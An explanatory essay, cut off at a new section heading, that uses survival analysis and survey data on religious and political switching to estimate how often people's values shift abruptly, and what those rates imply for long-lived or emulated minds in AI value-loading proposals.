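# How often people's values change abruptly, and what the rates imply for minds that live very long

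## The question and the tools for answering it

An abrupt value shift is a lasting change in a person's central commitments that happens quickly compared with a lifetime. The classic example is religious conversion, and others include loss of faith and radicalization. Sociologists and psychologists have long counted these shifts, mostly to find out who changes and why. The counts also bear on what would happen to a person over 1,000 years of thinking if they had some chance of such a shift each year.

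Intuition is a poor guide to how small yearly chances add up. If people had a one in a hundred chance each year of an abrupt change in values, about nine in ten would come through a decade unchanged, but almost nobody would come through a millennium unchanged. If the chance instead fell to zero by the age of forty, the other 960 years would add no risk. What the rates imply for very long-lived minds therefore depends on what the yearly chance is at ages no one has ever reached.

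The question comes from proposals to let a human mind deliberate for far longer than a human life. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) specified a goal for an AI system this way, though he did not think it an adequate solution to controlling AI. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes the scheme as making a mathematical model of a single human brain, letting it reflect for centuries on what is good, and giving the AI whatever values it arrives at. Other proposals, such as *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, would get a similar mind by training a system to imitate a person. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues that imitation is unlikely to cause human extinction. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of Christiano's idea, one commenter objected that the simulated person would have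 to hold their own values steady throughout, which the commenter thought far too hard for one person.

A mind of this kind might run faster or slower than a brain, so its time is counted in subjective years, which are years as the mind itself lives them. An emulation (a computer model of a particular person's brain) that ran a thousand times faster than the original would live 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. A "long-lived mind" is any human mind, emulation or faithful imitation that accumulates far more subjective years than any person has lived.

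### What counts as an abrupt value shift

People change their values through conversation, social pressure, joining a new culture or simply reading, and *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) notes that the change is sometimes dramatic. It can also be gradual. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Value drift* uses that term for any change over time in the values of a person or an AI system, often one that nobody intended. A researcher can measure how far someone's values moved between the ages of thirty and fifty, but if the change was gradual, there are no distinct events from which to calculate a rate. Rates of abrupt change therefore leave out gradual drift, and a long-lived mind could go 1,000 years without an abrupt shift and still end up with values very different from those it started with.

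Abrupt and gradual changes are hard to tell apart in practice. A conversion that takes one evening may follow ten years of doubt, and a survey that compares two dates cannot show whether the change happened suddenly or over years.

Religious switching is the best-measured stand-in for an abrupt value shift. A person has switched if their current religious identity, which may be no religion, differs from the one they grew up with. Kasselstrand (2020), in *Statistical Approaches to Leaving Religion*, describes the usual method, which is to ask people which religion they belonged to as children and which they belong to now, and compare the answers. The method is cheap because it needs only one survey, but it relies on memory and captures how people identify better than what they believe. Kasselstrand points out that many Scandinavians identify with their national church without believing in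 God. Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, avoid the memory problem, but they are expensive and rare.

Radicalization is coming to accept illegal or violent methods for a political or religious cause. Databases of radicalization mostly record the acts that follow, so they miss people who came to accept such methods but never acted. A change of worldview is the broadest of the measurable forms and the hardest to count, because someone can replace their whole picture of how the world works without changing church or breaking any law, and may leave no record beyond a different answer on a questionnaire.

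### A hundred people over five years

The mathematics for studying abrupt changes in values is called survival analysis, and it comes from medicine and demography. It deals with the time until an event happens. The event is often death, but Rodríguez notes in *Survival Models* that the same techniques work for age at marriage or the length of stay in a job.

Suppose a researcher recruits 100 people and interviews them once a year for five years, recording each time who has had an abrupt value shift since the last interview. Some people drop out of the study after an interview. The figures below are invented, and the rate is set high to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

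| Year | Unchanged and under observation at the start | Shift during the year | Drop out at the end of the year | Chance of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 80 | 8 | 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 70 | 7 | 3 | 10% |
| 4 | 60 | 6 | 4 | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| Total | 360 person-years | 36 | 19 | 10% |

The yearly number of shifts falls by half, from 10 to 5, because fewer unchanged people remain each year. The fraction of them who change stays the same, so the decline doesn't mean that these people are settling down. That fraction is the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in the next year to someone who has not yet experienced it.

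The first column of counts adds up to 360 person-years. A person-year is one person observed for one year while still at risk of the event. Dividing 36 shifts by 360 person-years gives a hazard rate of 0.10 per year for the whole study. The University of Helsinki's *Statistical methods in public health* gives the same formula, total events divided by total observation time, but warns that a single rate may be unrealistic over a long period, so it is better to split the period into bands and calculate a rate for each.

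Splitting time into bands also causes a problem, because the late bands can contain very few person-years. The Helsinki notes give an example with three subjects and three five-year bands. The first band contains 13 person-years and one event, the second 9 person-years and no event, and the third only 2 person-years and one event, so a single person's event raises the estimated rate in the third band to one half per year. Late bands contain little data in real studies too. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, advise cutting survival curves short where few people remain under observation, because the far end is so uncertain. Nearly all of a 1,000-year span would lie in that far end.

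### From a yearly chance to a thousand years

The survival probability, S(t), is the chance of reaching time t without the event. In medicine that usually means staying alive, and for values it means still holding the commitments one had at the start. In the invented study, a person who starts a year unchanged has a 0.9 chance of finishing it unchanged. Multiplying 0.9 by itself for five years gives 0.59, so about 59 percent of people would be unchanged after five years if everyone stayed under observation.

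Multiplying a thousand such numbers is clumsy, and there is an easier way. Take a hazard rate of h per year and cut the year into n equal slices, each with a chance h/n of a shift. The chance of getting through every slice is (1 − h/n) multiplied by itself n times, and as the slices become finer this approaches exp(−h), the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −h. Chances for successive years multiply, and multiplying powers of e means adding their exponents. So one can add up the hazard rates for all the years first and take the exponential once at the end:

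S(t) = exp(−H(t))

H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the area under the hazard rate's curve up to time t. Rodríguez describes it as the sum of the risks a person faces up to that time. Clark and colleagues also interpret it as the number of events expected per person if the event could repeat. The second interpretation suits value shifts because they can repeat.

At a rate of 0.10 a year, H is 0.5 after five years, and the formula gives exp(−0.5) = 0.61, slightly more than the table's 0.59. They differ because the formula uses the rate at each instant, while the table counts a full year at risk for everyone, even people who changed partway through the year. Counting half a year for each of the 36 people who changed reduces the total to 342 person-years and raises the rate to 0.105, and the formula then gives 0.59. At yearly chances of one percent or less, the difference hardly matters.

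At a constant 1 percent a year, H after 1,000 years is 10, so the chance of no shift is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The same person could expect about ten shifts in that time. At 0.1 percent a year, H is 1 and 37 percent of such minds would be unchanged after 1,000 years. At 0.01 percent, 90 percent would be. These shares depend only on the total H, not on how the risk is spread over time. A rate of 10 percent a year for ten years, then zero, also gives an H of 1, so 37 percent would be unchanged at year ten and at year 1,000.

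S(t) depends only on the first shift after the clock starts. Someone who loses a faith at thirty and regains it at forty counts as changed, even though their values at fifty may be the same as at twenty.

### People whose change nobody saw

Of the 100 people in the table, 36 shifted under observation. For the other 64 (19 who dropped out and 45 who finished the study unchanged), the time of any shift is unknown, and there may never be one. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation ended before the event happened. Clark and colleagues list three causes: the study closes, researchers lose contact with the person, or some other event makes further observation impossible. In studies of values, that other event is usually death, so even a perfect study that followed everyone from birth would censor those who died unchanged.

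The year-by-year multiplication gives the correct five-year figure for the invented group, 41 percent, because it counts each person for as long as they were under observation. Counting the dropouts as unchanged gives a figure that is too low, 36 percent (36 shifts among 100 people), while excluding them gives one that is too high, 44 percent (36 among 81).

Even that works only if the people who drop out are as likely to change later as the people who stay, and there is good reason to doubt this for values. A church member who is losing her faith may well stop answering her church's letters, and the study then misses the kind of person it was meant to count. Columbia Public Health's *Time-To-Event Data Analysis* says that no definitive test for this problem exists and suggests calculating the best and worst cases. In the table, the five-year share could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none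 of the 19 dropouts changed by the end, to 55 percent, if they all did.

Most published figures on religious switching are shares, such as the percentage of adults who no longer belong to their childhood religion, rather than rates. Such a share resembles prevalence, which the University of Washington's *Introduction to Epidemiology in Global Health* describes as a proportion without a unit. A rate has person-time as its denominator, according to HealthKnowledge's guide to measures of disease. In a lung cancer trial, 81 percent of one treatment group relapsed and 69 percent of the other. Clark and colleagues call these figures potentially misleading because they don't account for how long the patients had been in remission before relapsing.

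For values, the difference can be large. Suppose that 30 percent of a group have left their childhood religion, and that the clock starts at age 15. If they are now 25, the average hazard rate was about 3.6 percent a year. If they are 75, it was about 0.6 percent. The sixty-year average would be the same whether the departures were spread evenly or all happened before age 25, but these two histories have opposite implications for a mind that lives to 1,000. Telling them apart requires the dates of departure, or at least people's ages at the time, like the data sociologists have collected on people leaving Dutch churches.

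### Four shapes the rate might take

If the risk of conversion is constant, a person of seventy is as likely to convert in the next year as a person of twenty. The cumulative hazard then grows linearly with time, so a mind that lives long enough will eventually undergo a shift, however low the rate.

The risk might instead be confined to youth. People's commitments would be open to revision for a period, perhaps from the mid-teens to the late twenties, and afterwards the rate would drop to zero or too close to zero to measure. Rodríguez notes that an event is certain to happen only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit, and that many events, such as marriage, are not certain. If the rate is exactly zero after youth, the cumulative hazard levels off, and a mind that reaches forty unchanged stays unchanged. If the rate is only too low to measure, it could still add up to a substantial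 risk over 1,000 years, as the arithmetic for 0.1 percent showed.

The rate might also keep falling without ever reaching zero, in which case the outcome depends on how fast it falls. If it halves every decade, its total over time stays below a fixed limit, and some minds never change. If it falls only in inverse proportion to age, so that a mind of 200 has half the rate of a mind of 100, the total grows without limit and every mind eventually shifts. Over a human lifetime, the two curves can be hard to tell apart.

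Finally, the rate of abrupt change may depend little on age. Marriage, migration, war or a new circle of friends may set it instead, and young people may change more often simply because more happens to them. Kasselstrand describes a similar long-running dispute among sociologists of religion, who try to separate the effects of growing older, of belonging to a particular generation, and of conditions at a particular time that change the rate at all ages (period effects). If circumstances set the rate, no single curve describes a long-lived mind, because its cumulative hazard depends on what happens to it. It is then also hard to decide whether to measure the rate in subjective or calendar time. An emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than the world around it would receive very little outside news in a subjective year, and a rate per calendar year of ordinary human life would not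 apply to it directly.

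## The view that the risk is constant

The simplest assumption is that the yearly risk of an abrupt value shift never changes. If so, even a low risk makes a shift nearly certain in a long enough life. The assumption requires people to stay open to change all their lives, and there is some evidence that they do.

### Evidence that adults stay open

Older people change their opinions more than their reputation suggests. *Old Dogs, New Opinions* (Conner, 2008) reports on a study by the sociologist Nicholas Danigelis and colleagues, who examined the political attitudes of 46,510 American adults between 1972 and 2004. The questions covered women and black people, civil rights for unpopular groups such as communists and atheists, and personal matters such as divorce and the right to die. On most measures, people aged 60 and over became more liberal faster than people under 40, and the older group's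 attitudes changed on every measure. However, each survey used a new sample, so the results show that the average opinion of older people moved, but not how many individuals changed or whether anyone changed suddenly.

Research on persuasion also suggests that resistance to change can be temporary. In *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course*, Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009) describe a series of studies in which openness to persuasion is high in young adults, falls sharply through middle age and then rises again in late adulthood. They attribute part of the dip to middle-aged Americans holding more positions of power, because others expect people in those positions to be firm. Among 912 working adults surveyed in 1991, authority over other workers rose until midlife and then declined. If this explanation is right, middle-aged people have not lost the ability to change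 their minds. But because openness dips and recovers, the finding is better evidence that people remain able to change throughout life than that they change at a constant rate.

In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023), Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues used two longer German panel studies, one that followed peace activists over 18 years and one that followed a representative sample over 26 years. All the values they measured kept changing until age 40, though more slowly than in youth. Most people would probably have predicted little change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, 887 Americans surveyed expected personality to change less over a lifetime than things like health and well-being. But data on 166,971 people in eight panel studies showed that personality changed about as much as many other aspects of life, and more than self-esteem or life satisfaction.

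Over a lifetime, the link between a person's early and late personality can be hard to detect. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) used teachers' ratings of 1,208 Scottish schoolchildren on six characteristics, including perseverance and conscientiousness. Sixty-three years later, 174 of them rated themselves on the same scale and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. Simple correlations showed no significant stability in any characteristic. A model that allowed for differences between raters showed it only in stability of moods. Teachers and 77-year-olds may apply different standards, so some of the apparent change is probably measurement error.

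None of these studies counted abrupt shifts, and much of the change they recorded was gradual. They make it less plausible that the rate of abrupt shifts falls to exactly zero in adulthood, but they don't show that the rate is constant.

### The waiting time at a constant rate

If the hazard rate is always h, its graph is a horizontal line, and the area under that line up to time t is h multiplied by t. The cumulative hazard is therefore H(t) = ht, and the general formula for the survival probability becomes:

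S(t) = exp(−ht)

If the risk is constant, the time until a change follows an exponential distribution. According to *Exponential*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, this is the only distribution with a constant rate. The handbook gives the arrival of cosmic rays as a natural example.

The average wait for the first shift is 1/h. A rate of 1 percent a year means one shift for every 100 person-years, so people wait 100 years on average. Rodríguez proves that, for waiting times in general, the mean equals the area under the survival curve, which is also 1/h for exp(−ht). The median wait is shorter, at about 0.69/h, because a few very long waits raise the average.

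A constant rate also means that a mind's past stability doesn't affect its chance of changing in the future. A mind that has already lasted 500 years unchanged has a chance of exp(−600h) / exp(−500h) = exp(−100h) of lasting another century, the same as a new mind's chance of lasting its first. This is realistic for cosmic rays but doubtful for people, since someone who has kept a faith through fifty years of argument and bereavement seems less likely to lose it next year than someone who joined last month. Rodríguez considers the exponential distribution probably too simple to be useful in applications on its own.

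### Extrapolating from Dutch churches

Sociologists who studied people leaving Dutch churches recorded 186 departures in 17,934 person-years, a pooled rate of about 1.04 percent a year. At that rate, the average wait before leaving would be 96 years, and half of people would leave within 67 years.

Over 1,000 years the cumulative hazard is 10.4, so a mind could expect about ten shifts. Its chance of having none is exp(−10.4), or about one in 32,000. The extrapolation treats years from different lives as interchangeable. The Dutch total is about 18,000 person-years, equivalent to eighteen minds living 1,000 years each, and the 186 departures come to about ten per mind.

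Sampling error barely affects the conclusion. With 186 events, the true rate could be between about 0.89 and 1.19 percent a year. The chance of no shift in 1,000 years would then be between one in 7,000 and one in 140,000, which is negligible either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the rate stays the same outside the ages and conditions covered by those 17,934 person-years.

The figure of ten shifts also depends on assuming that people who have changed once go on changing at the same rate, including changing back. The Dutch rate covers only the first change, because someone who has left a church can't leave it again without first going back.

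### Minds that change back

The survival probability counts a mind as changed even if it later returns to its original values, so finding the share of minds that hold their original values at a given time requires a different model.

Suppose there are two worldviews. The mind leaves its original one at a rate of a per year and, when it holds the other, returns at a rate of b per year. Let p be the chance that it holds the original worldview at a given moment. Departures reduce p at a rate of a × p, and returns increase it at a rate of b × (1 − p). The two flows balance when:

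a × p = b × (1 − p), which gives p = b/(a + b)

A mind that starts in its original worldview approaches this level gradually:

p(t) = b/(a + b) + [a/(a + b)] × exp(−(a + b)t)

If b is zero, nobody returns, and the formula reduces to the constant-rate formula, exp(−at). If instead the leaving rate is the Dutch 1.04 percent and the return rate is 0.26 percent, a figure invented for the example, the long-run share is 0.26/1.30, or 20 percent. After 1,000 years, one mind in five would hold its original worldview, although only one in 32,000 would have held it throughout.

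There are usually more than two worldviews to choose from. Evolutionary biologists have a model in which a trait can take any of k forms and moves from its current form to each of the others at the same rate, q. *Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* applies it to the loss of limbs in lizards and snakes. A mind with k equally attractive worldviews leaves its original one at a total rate of (k − 1)q and returns to it at rate q. The two-worldview formula then gives the original a long-run share of q/(kq), or 1/k.

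The table keeps the total leaving rate at the Dutch 1.04 percent and varies the number of worldviews.

| | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never changed | 35% | 0.003% |
| Holds the original worldview, 2 available | 56% | 50% |
| Holds the original worldview, 10 available | 38% | 10% |
| Holds the original worldview, 100 available | 36% | 1% |

If there are ten equally attractive worldviews, then after 1,000 years a mind that began with one of them is hardly more likely to hold it than a mind that began with any other. This would be a serious problem for a scheme like Christiano's, which takes whatever values the simulated person ends up with, because those values would be close to a random draw from the ten. A mind that acts during those 1,000 years could also do something irreversible while it held other values, even if it later returned to its original ones.

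Real worldviews are unlikely to be equally attractive, and the biologists' model can be extended to allow a different rate for each kind of change. If a second worldview is ten times harder to leave than the original, b is a tenth of a, and the mind spends an average of one year in eleven with its original values. If the second worldview is impossible to leave, the mind eventually enters it and stays. Under this model, a mind that lives very long therefore tends to spend more of its time in worldviews that are harder to leave, whether or not they are right.

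The model also assumes that the chance of each change depends only on the current state. In biology, this means a lineage that has just evolved feathers is as likely to lose them as one that has had them for millions of years. But a person who has left a childhood faith still has memories of it and perhaps family in it, so returning may be easier than joining a third religion. In that case, the share of minds with their original values would be higher than 1/k.

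### Hanson's random walk

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that values may drift without limit. He says they have moved steadily away from their starting point throughout history, in a way that looks like a random walk, a path made of many steps in unpredictable directions. The typical distance of such a path from its start keeps growing with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 steps take it about ten times as far as 100. Hanson also expects the drift to accelerate, because it roughly keeps pace with social change, which has sped up over history. People who care much less about values the further they are from their own should therefore expect the distant future to look very wrong.

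Hanson's argument is about societies, and it does not transfer directly to one mind. Several of the causes he lists, such as groups gaining or losing influence and competition making the winners' values more common, require many people. A society can replace all its values without any member changing their own, because the old die and the young disagree with them. There is good evidence for random drift at this level. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, found that a simple drift model explains how popularity is distributed among first names, archaeological pottery and technology patents. But the model describes which variants become common in a population, not how a person's commitments change.

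Hanson includes drift within individuals among his causes but gives no rate for it. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, which is closer to the question of long-lived minds, he sees no reason to expect digital minds to have very different natural rates of internal drift from ours, provided they inherit our mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural activists. But his subject there is still cultures and the selection among them. An emulation that spends 1,000 subjective years thinking alone has no surrounding culture to drift with, which might make its values more stable, or less stable if a culture had been helping to keep them steady.

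Personality research gives some reason to doubt that a person drifts without limit. If everyone's traits followed a random walk, the correlation between people's early and later scores would fall towards zero over time. Fraley and Roberts (2005), in *Patterns of Continuity*, show that researchers can easily miss the difference. A set of correlations from adult studies, averaging about 0.65, fits both a curve that eventually falls to zero and one that levels off at about 0.55. They reanalysed 3,218 correlations from 124 samples. For neuroticism, the correlation between infancy and later ages fell quickly at first but then levelled off at about 0.2 to 0.3, as it would if people tended to return to a personal baseline. However, the figures they present stop at age 30, and Harris and colleagues found almost no stability over 63 years, which is evidence against such a baseline. Neuroticism is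 also a trait of temperament, and a person's values can change, as in a conversion, without any change in neuroticism.

### What the pooled rate hides

The main objection to the constant-rate view is that a pooled average can hide large differences by age. *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) tested two accounts of how openness to attitude change varies with age. In one, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, then their openness drops steeply and stays low. In the other, they become gradually more resistant throughout life. If either account also holds for abrupt value shifts, the pooled rate would be too high for a 500-year-old mind, because it includes the higher rates of young people.

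A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a study finds 100 departures in 10,000 person-years. At that pooled rate of 1 percent a year, almost no mind would last 1,000 years unchanged. But if 95 of the departures occurred in the 3,000 person-years before age thirty, the other 7,000 person-years contain only five, a rate of about 0.07 percent a year. A mind that reached thirty unchanged and kept that lower rate would have a 49 percent chance of lasting another 1,000 years.

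Defenders of the constant-rate view can accept all of this and reply that it only postpones an abrupt change. Settled adults still have a low residual rate after the peak of youth. If that rate is constant at 0.07 percent a year, the average wait is 1,400 years instead of 100, and the chance of lasting 10,000 years is about one in 1,300. Engineers reason similarly about machines, which often fail at a high rate when new and then at a low, steady rate for most of their working lives. The NIST handbook recommends the exponential distribution for that steady period, even though it doesn't fit the machine's whole life.

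The reply depends on the residual rate being constant as well as above zero, and five departures are too few to show that it is constant. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.17 percent. The five departures are also compatible with a rate that was still falling when the study ended.

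## The view that the risk belongs to youth

The constant-rate view fits poorly with the ages at which people change their values. Most people who leave or join a religion do so before thirty, and political loyalties seem to form at about the same ages. Defenders of the youth view conclude that commitments settle by about thirty. On their view, a mind copied from a fifty-year-old would start out past the risky years, and another 1,000 years of thinking would add little or no risk of an abrupt shift.

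### When Americans change religion

The most recent large surveys come from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) draws on two of them. In the first, of 36,908 adults in 2023 and 2024, 35 percent had a different religious identity from the one they grew up with. This includes people who grew up with no religion and later joined one, but not moves between Protestant denominations, such as from Methodist to Baptist. In the second, in May 2025, Alper and colleagues asked 2,476 people whose religious identity had changed how old they were when it changed.

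| Age at the switch | Share of switchers |
|---|---|
| 12 or younger | 17% |
| 13–17 | 29% |
| 18–29 | 39% |
| 30–49 | 11% |
| 50 or older | 3% |

Of the people who had switched religion, 85 percent had done so by the age of 30, and 46 percent as children or teenagers. People who give up religion altogether tend to do it especially early. Of those who grew up in a religion and now have none, 53 percent left before turning 18 and another 36 percent before turning 30. Among people who moved from one religion to another, or who joined one after growing up without any, only about three in ten had done so by 18.

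A sample of all adults overstates the share of switching that happens in youth, because its younger members may still switch later. But Alper and colleagues found that even Americans aged 65 and over, who have had at least 35 years since turning thirty in which to switch, were far more likely to have switched before thirty than after. If people switched at a constant rate from age 13, at the pooled Dutch figure of 1.04 percent a year, only about 35 percent of those who had switched by age 72 would have done so before thirty.

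Older Americans are also more likely to have kept their childhood religion. Among Americans raised in a religion, 74 percent of those aged 65 and over still identify with it, compared with 55 percent of those under 30. A larger share of the younger group has left, despite having had decades less time to do so. However, the two groups grew up in different times, which could explain some or all of the gap.

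The youth view fits people who grew up without a religion less well. Of these, 46 percent of those aged 65 and over now have a religion, compared with 20 percent of those under 30. Alper and colleagues point out that the older people have had longer to change. Joining a religion may therefore depend less on being young than leaving one does.

An older survey also found change concentrated in youth, though less strongly. The Barna Group, a US company that surveys religious life, interviewed 2,004 adults by telephone in 2008 and 2009. *Do Americans Change Faiths?* (Barna, 2010) reports that 26 percent said they had changed faith or significantly changed their faith views. Their median age when they changed was 22, and 68 percent of them changed before thirty. David Kinnaman, who directed the research, concluded that most Americans form their spiritual commitments as children and teenagers and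 usually keep them for life.

Barna's share who changed before thirty is lower than Pew's 85 percent. Barna also counted significant changes of view within a faith, which may happen later than changes of affiliation. Americans may also be switching earlier than they used to, but two surveys with different questions can't establish that.

### Dutch church members, year by year

Pew gives a single figure for ages 30 to 49, which can't show when in those twenty years the risk falls. The sociologists Ariana Need and Nan Dirk De Graaf published more detailed results in 1996, in the study that recorded 186 departures in 17,934 person-years. They analysed 653 people with religious parents from a national sample of Dutch people aged 21 to 64, which Ultee and Ganzeboom describe in *Familie-enquête Nederlandse bevolking 1992-1993*.

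Need and De Graaf divided each person's life into yearly records. A woman who left her church at 22 has a 0 for each year she stayed and a 1 for the year she left. A man who was still a member when interviewed at 50 has only 0s. Nobody contributes records after leaving or after the interview, so the method accounts for censoring. The 653 people averaged about 27 records each.

The researchers then fitted a discrete-time logit model, which estimates the chance p that a given record contains a departure. The model works with the odds, p/(1 − p), which are the chance of leaving divided by the chance of staying:

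log(p/(1 − p)) = a(age) + the effects of other characteristics

The term a(age) takes a separate value for each age band, so the researchers did not have to assume that the risk rises, falls or stays the same with age. Raising e to the power of the difference between two bands' values gives the ratio of their odds. The table shows the approximate odds of leaving relative to those at ages 19–20.

| Age | Odds of leaving in a given year |
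|---|---|
| 17–18 | 0.79 |
| 19–20 | 1 (the comparison group) |
| 29–30 | 0.18 |
| 31–34 | 0.05 |
| 40–49 | 0.05 |
| Over 50 | 0.12 |

When the yearly chance of leaving is small, the odds are almost equal to the hazard rate. If 5 percent of members left in a year at ages 19–20, an odds ratio of 0.05 would mean that about 0.26 percent left in a year at ages 31–34.

By people's early thirties, the odds of leaving were about a twentieth of those at 19–20, and they were about the same in the forties. If people became steadily more settled with age, the odds should have kept falling. The youth view predicts the steep drop and the flat stretch after it, but it also predicts that the odds would level off at zero, and they stayed above it.

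The apparent rise in the departure rate after age fifty could easily be due to chance. Only about eight of the 186 departures came after age forty. Suppose four of those came after fifty, and people over fifty contributed about a third of the person-years after forty. If the true rate were constant after forty, four or more of the eight would still fall after fifty about three times in ten.

### Political loyalties

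Political scientists have found a similar pattern in attitudes and voting. Krosnick and Alwin tested the "impressionable years" hypothesis, that openness to change drops steeply early in life, and its rival, that resistance to change grows gradually. They used three sets of American election interviews, from 1956–1960, 1972–1976 and 1980, in which researchers interviewed the same people repeatedly.

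Someone who gives a different answer in a repeat interview may have changed their mind or may have answered carelessly. Three interviews are enough to separate the two. Careless answers weaken the correlation between any two interviews by about the same amount, while real change builds up and weakens it more over longer gaps. Suppose that answers two years apart have a correlation of 0.60 and answers four years apart have one of 0.54. Under the simplest model of this kind, a third of the variation in answers would be random error and the true correlation over two years would be 0.90, so the low raw correlation would come mostly from careless answers.

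Krosnick and Alwin's results supported the impressionable years hypothesis and went against the idea that resistance to change grows steadily with age. People aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers than middle-aged people, but Krosnick and Alwin attributed this to random error, based on their models. Their results are hard to reconcile with Eaton and colleagues' finding that openness to persuasion rises again in late adulthood. Both findings may be right if older people are easy to persuade in an experiment but seldom encounter anything that persuades them in daily life.

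Young people might also change more only because they have more experiences that could change them. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tests this using Watergate, the scandal that forced President Nixon to resign, because Americans of all ages were exposed to it. Young adults were still more sensitive to it, so exposure alone can't explain the difference in this case.

*The Great Society, Reagan's Revolution, and Generations of Presidential Voting* (Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach, 2021) is the largest political study, and it covers 215,693 survey responses about votes for president in the elections of 1960 to 2016. A voter's age and birth year together fix the year of the survey, so the data can't separate the effects of all three without a further assumption. Ghitza, Gelman and Auerbach therefore replaced the general effect of birth year with a measure of what voters had lived through, based on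 the president's approval rating in each year of their lives.

The model treats a voter's preference partly as a running tally. Each year contributes its approval rating multiplied by a weight that depends on the voter's age at the time:

tally = w(1) × x(1) + w(2) × x(2) + ... + w(current age) × x(current age)

Here x is the president's approval percentage minus 50, with the sign reversed for Democrats so that a positive number favours Republicans. For someone born in 1959, Eisenhower's 71 percent approval in 1960 makes x +21 at age one, and Kennedy's 88 percent in 1961 makes it −38 at age two. The researchers estimated the weights by finding which ones best explained how people voted decades later.

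The weights were close to zero in early childhood, highest between about 14 and 24, and then fell, returning to zero at about 60. Events at around 18 counted for nearly three times as much as events later in life. By 40, a generation's preferred party was almost fixed. Among white voters outside the South, the model explained 59 percent of the variation in voting, compared with 29 percent for a simpler model that left out what voters had lived through.

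Early political impressions can last for decades. White voters born in 1952, who grew up under Kennedy and Johnson, were consistently 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to support Democratic candidates than those born in 1968, who came of age under Carter, Reagan and the first President Bush.

But Ghitza and colleagues measured how groups voted, and a group's average can stay stable while many of its members switch sides in opposite directions. The generational effect was also more than twice as large for non-Hispanic white voters as for minorities. The estimate of zero after 60 is based on only part of the sample, because respondents born after 1956 had not reached that age by the last election in the data.

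The model also allows for change after youth. Voters born in 1952 were most favourable to the Democrats in 1968, but the events of the next 25 years or so cancelled out that leaning. Each later event counted for less, but there were many of them and most favoured the Republicans.

### How much risk remains after forty

The Dutch and American figures allow a rough estimate of the residual rate.

Need and De Graaf did not publish the number of person-years after forty, but the ages in the sample allow a rough estimate. If the 653 people were spread evenly between 21 and 64, they had lived an average of about 6.8 years past forty, counting zero for anyone younger, or about 4,450 years in total. About 72 percent had not left their church, which reduces the years at risk to about 3,200. Eight departures in 3,200 person-years is a rate of 0.25 percent a year.

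With only eight departures, chance alone makes the rate very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for a count of eight runs from about 3.5 to 15.8, which over an estimated 3,200 person-years gives a rate between 0.11 and 0.49 percent a year. This range does not include any error in the person-years estimate.

The Pew figures allow a similar calculation. Of every 100 American adults, about 46 are aged fifty or over, and together they have lived roughly 700 years since turning fifty. If about 70 percent of people reach fifty without switching, about 500 of those years were lived by people who had not switched before fifty. Of the 100 adults, 35 have switched, and about one of them (3 percent) did so at fifty or later. One switch in 500 person-years is a rate of 0.2 percent a year. The table gives rates for the other age bands from 13 upwards, calculated in the same way.

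| Age | Switches per 100 adults | Person-years at risk | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–17 | 10.2 | 445 | 2.3% |
| 18–29 | 13.7 | 830 | 1.6% |
| 30–49 | 3.9 | 880 | 0.4% |
| 50 or older | 1.1 | 500 | 0.2% |

These are rough estimates, and they combine people who grew up in different decades. Sampling error is less of a problem here than in the Dutch data, because 3 percent of 2,476 switchers is about 74 people. Rounding matters more, because a true share between 2.5 and 3.5 percent means the rate after fifty could be between about 0.18 and 0.25 percent. The figures also depend on people remembering correctly when they switched.

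In Barna's survey, 5 percent of respondents over forty had made a major shift in religious affiliation since turning forty. If they had lived an average of 17 or 18 years past that age, the rate was about 0.3 percent a year.

The three estimates are close enough to support a residual rate of roughly 0.2 percent a year, though anything from 0.1 to 0.5 percent is plausible. The estimates differ more on when the rate levels off. In the Dutch data, the rate seems to level off by the early thirties, while in the American data, the rate for ages 30 to 49 is still about twice the rate after fifty. The American figure for ages 30 to 49 may combine a higher rate in the early thirties with a lower one in the forties, or the rate may decline throughout.

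### Whether the window closes completely

Within a human lifetime, the view that the risk belongs to youth is roughly right. On the American estimates, the cumulative hazard of an abrupt shift in values from age 13 to 30 is about 0.31 (five years at 2.3 percent a year plus twelve at 1.6 percent). At a residual rate of 0.2 percent a year, the next fifty years add only 0.10, and the average wait for a shift would be 500 years.

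If the risk ended at 30, about 73 percent of people would never switch after 13, however long they lived, because exp(−0.31) is 0.73. But if a residual rate of 0.2 percent a year persisted, about 155 years at that rate would add as much risk as the years from 13 to 30. A mind copied at 50 would avoid the risk of youth but still face the residual rate.

Defenders of the youth view can reply that an average rate of 0.2 percent doesn't mean that everyone has the same risk. Suppose one settled adult in 25 still has a 5 percent chance of changing each year, and the other 24 have none. The average would still be 0.2 percent, but 96 percent of these adults would never change. Defenders can also argue that some late switches are not changes in central commitments, as when someone adopts a spouse's church without believing anything new. If all the late switches were of that kind, the true residual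 rate could be zero.

Surveys of this size could not confirm that the risk disappears after forty. Even if Need and De Graaf had found no departures in 3,200 person-years after that age, the data would have been compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.09 percent a year. At that rate, about 40 percent of minds would remain unchanged after 1,000 years.

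## The view that the risk keeps falling without reaching zero

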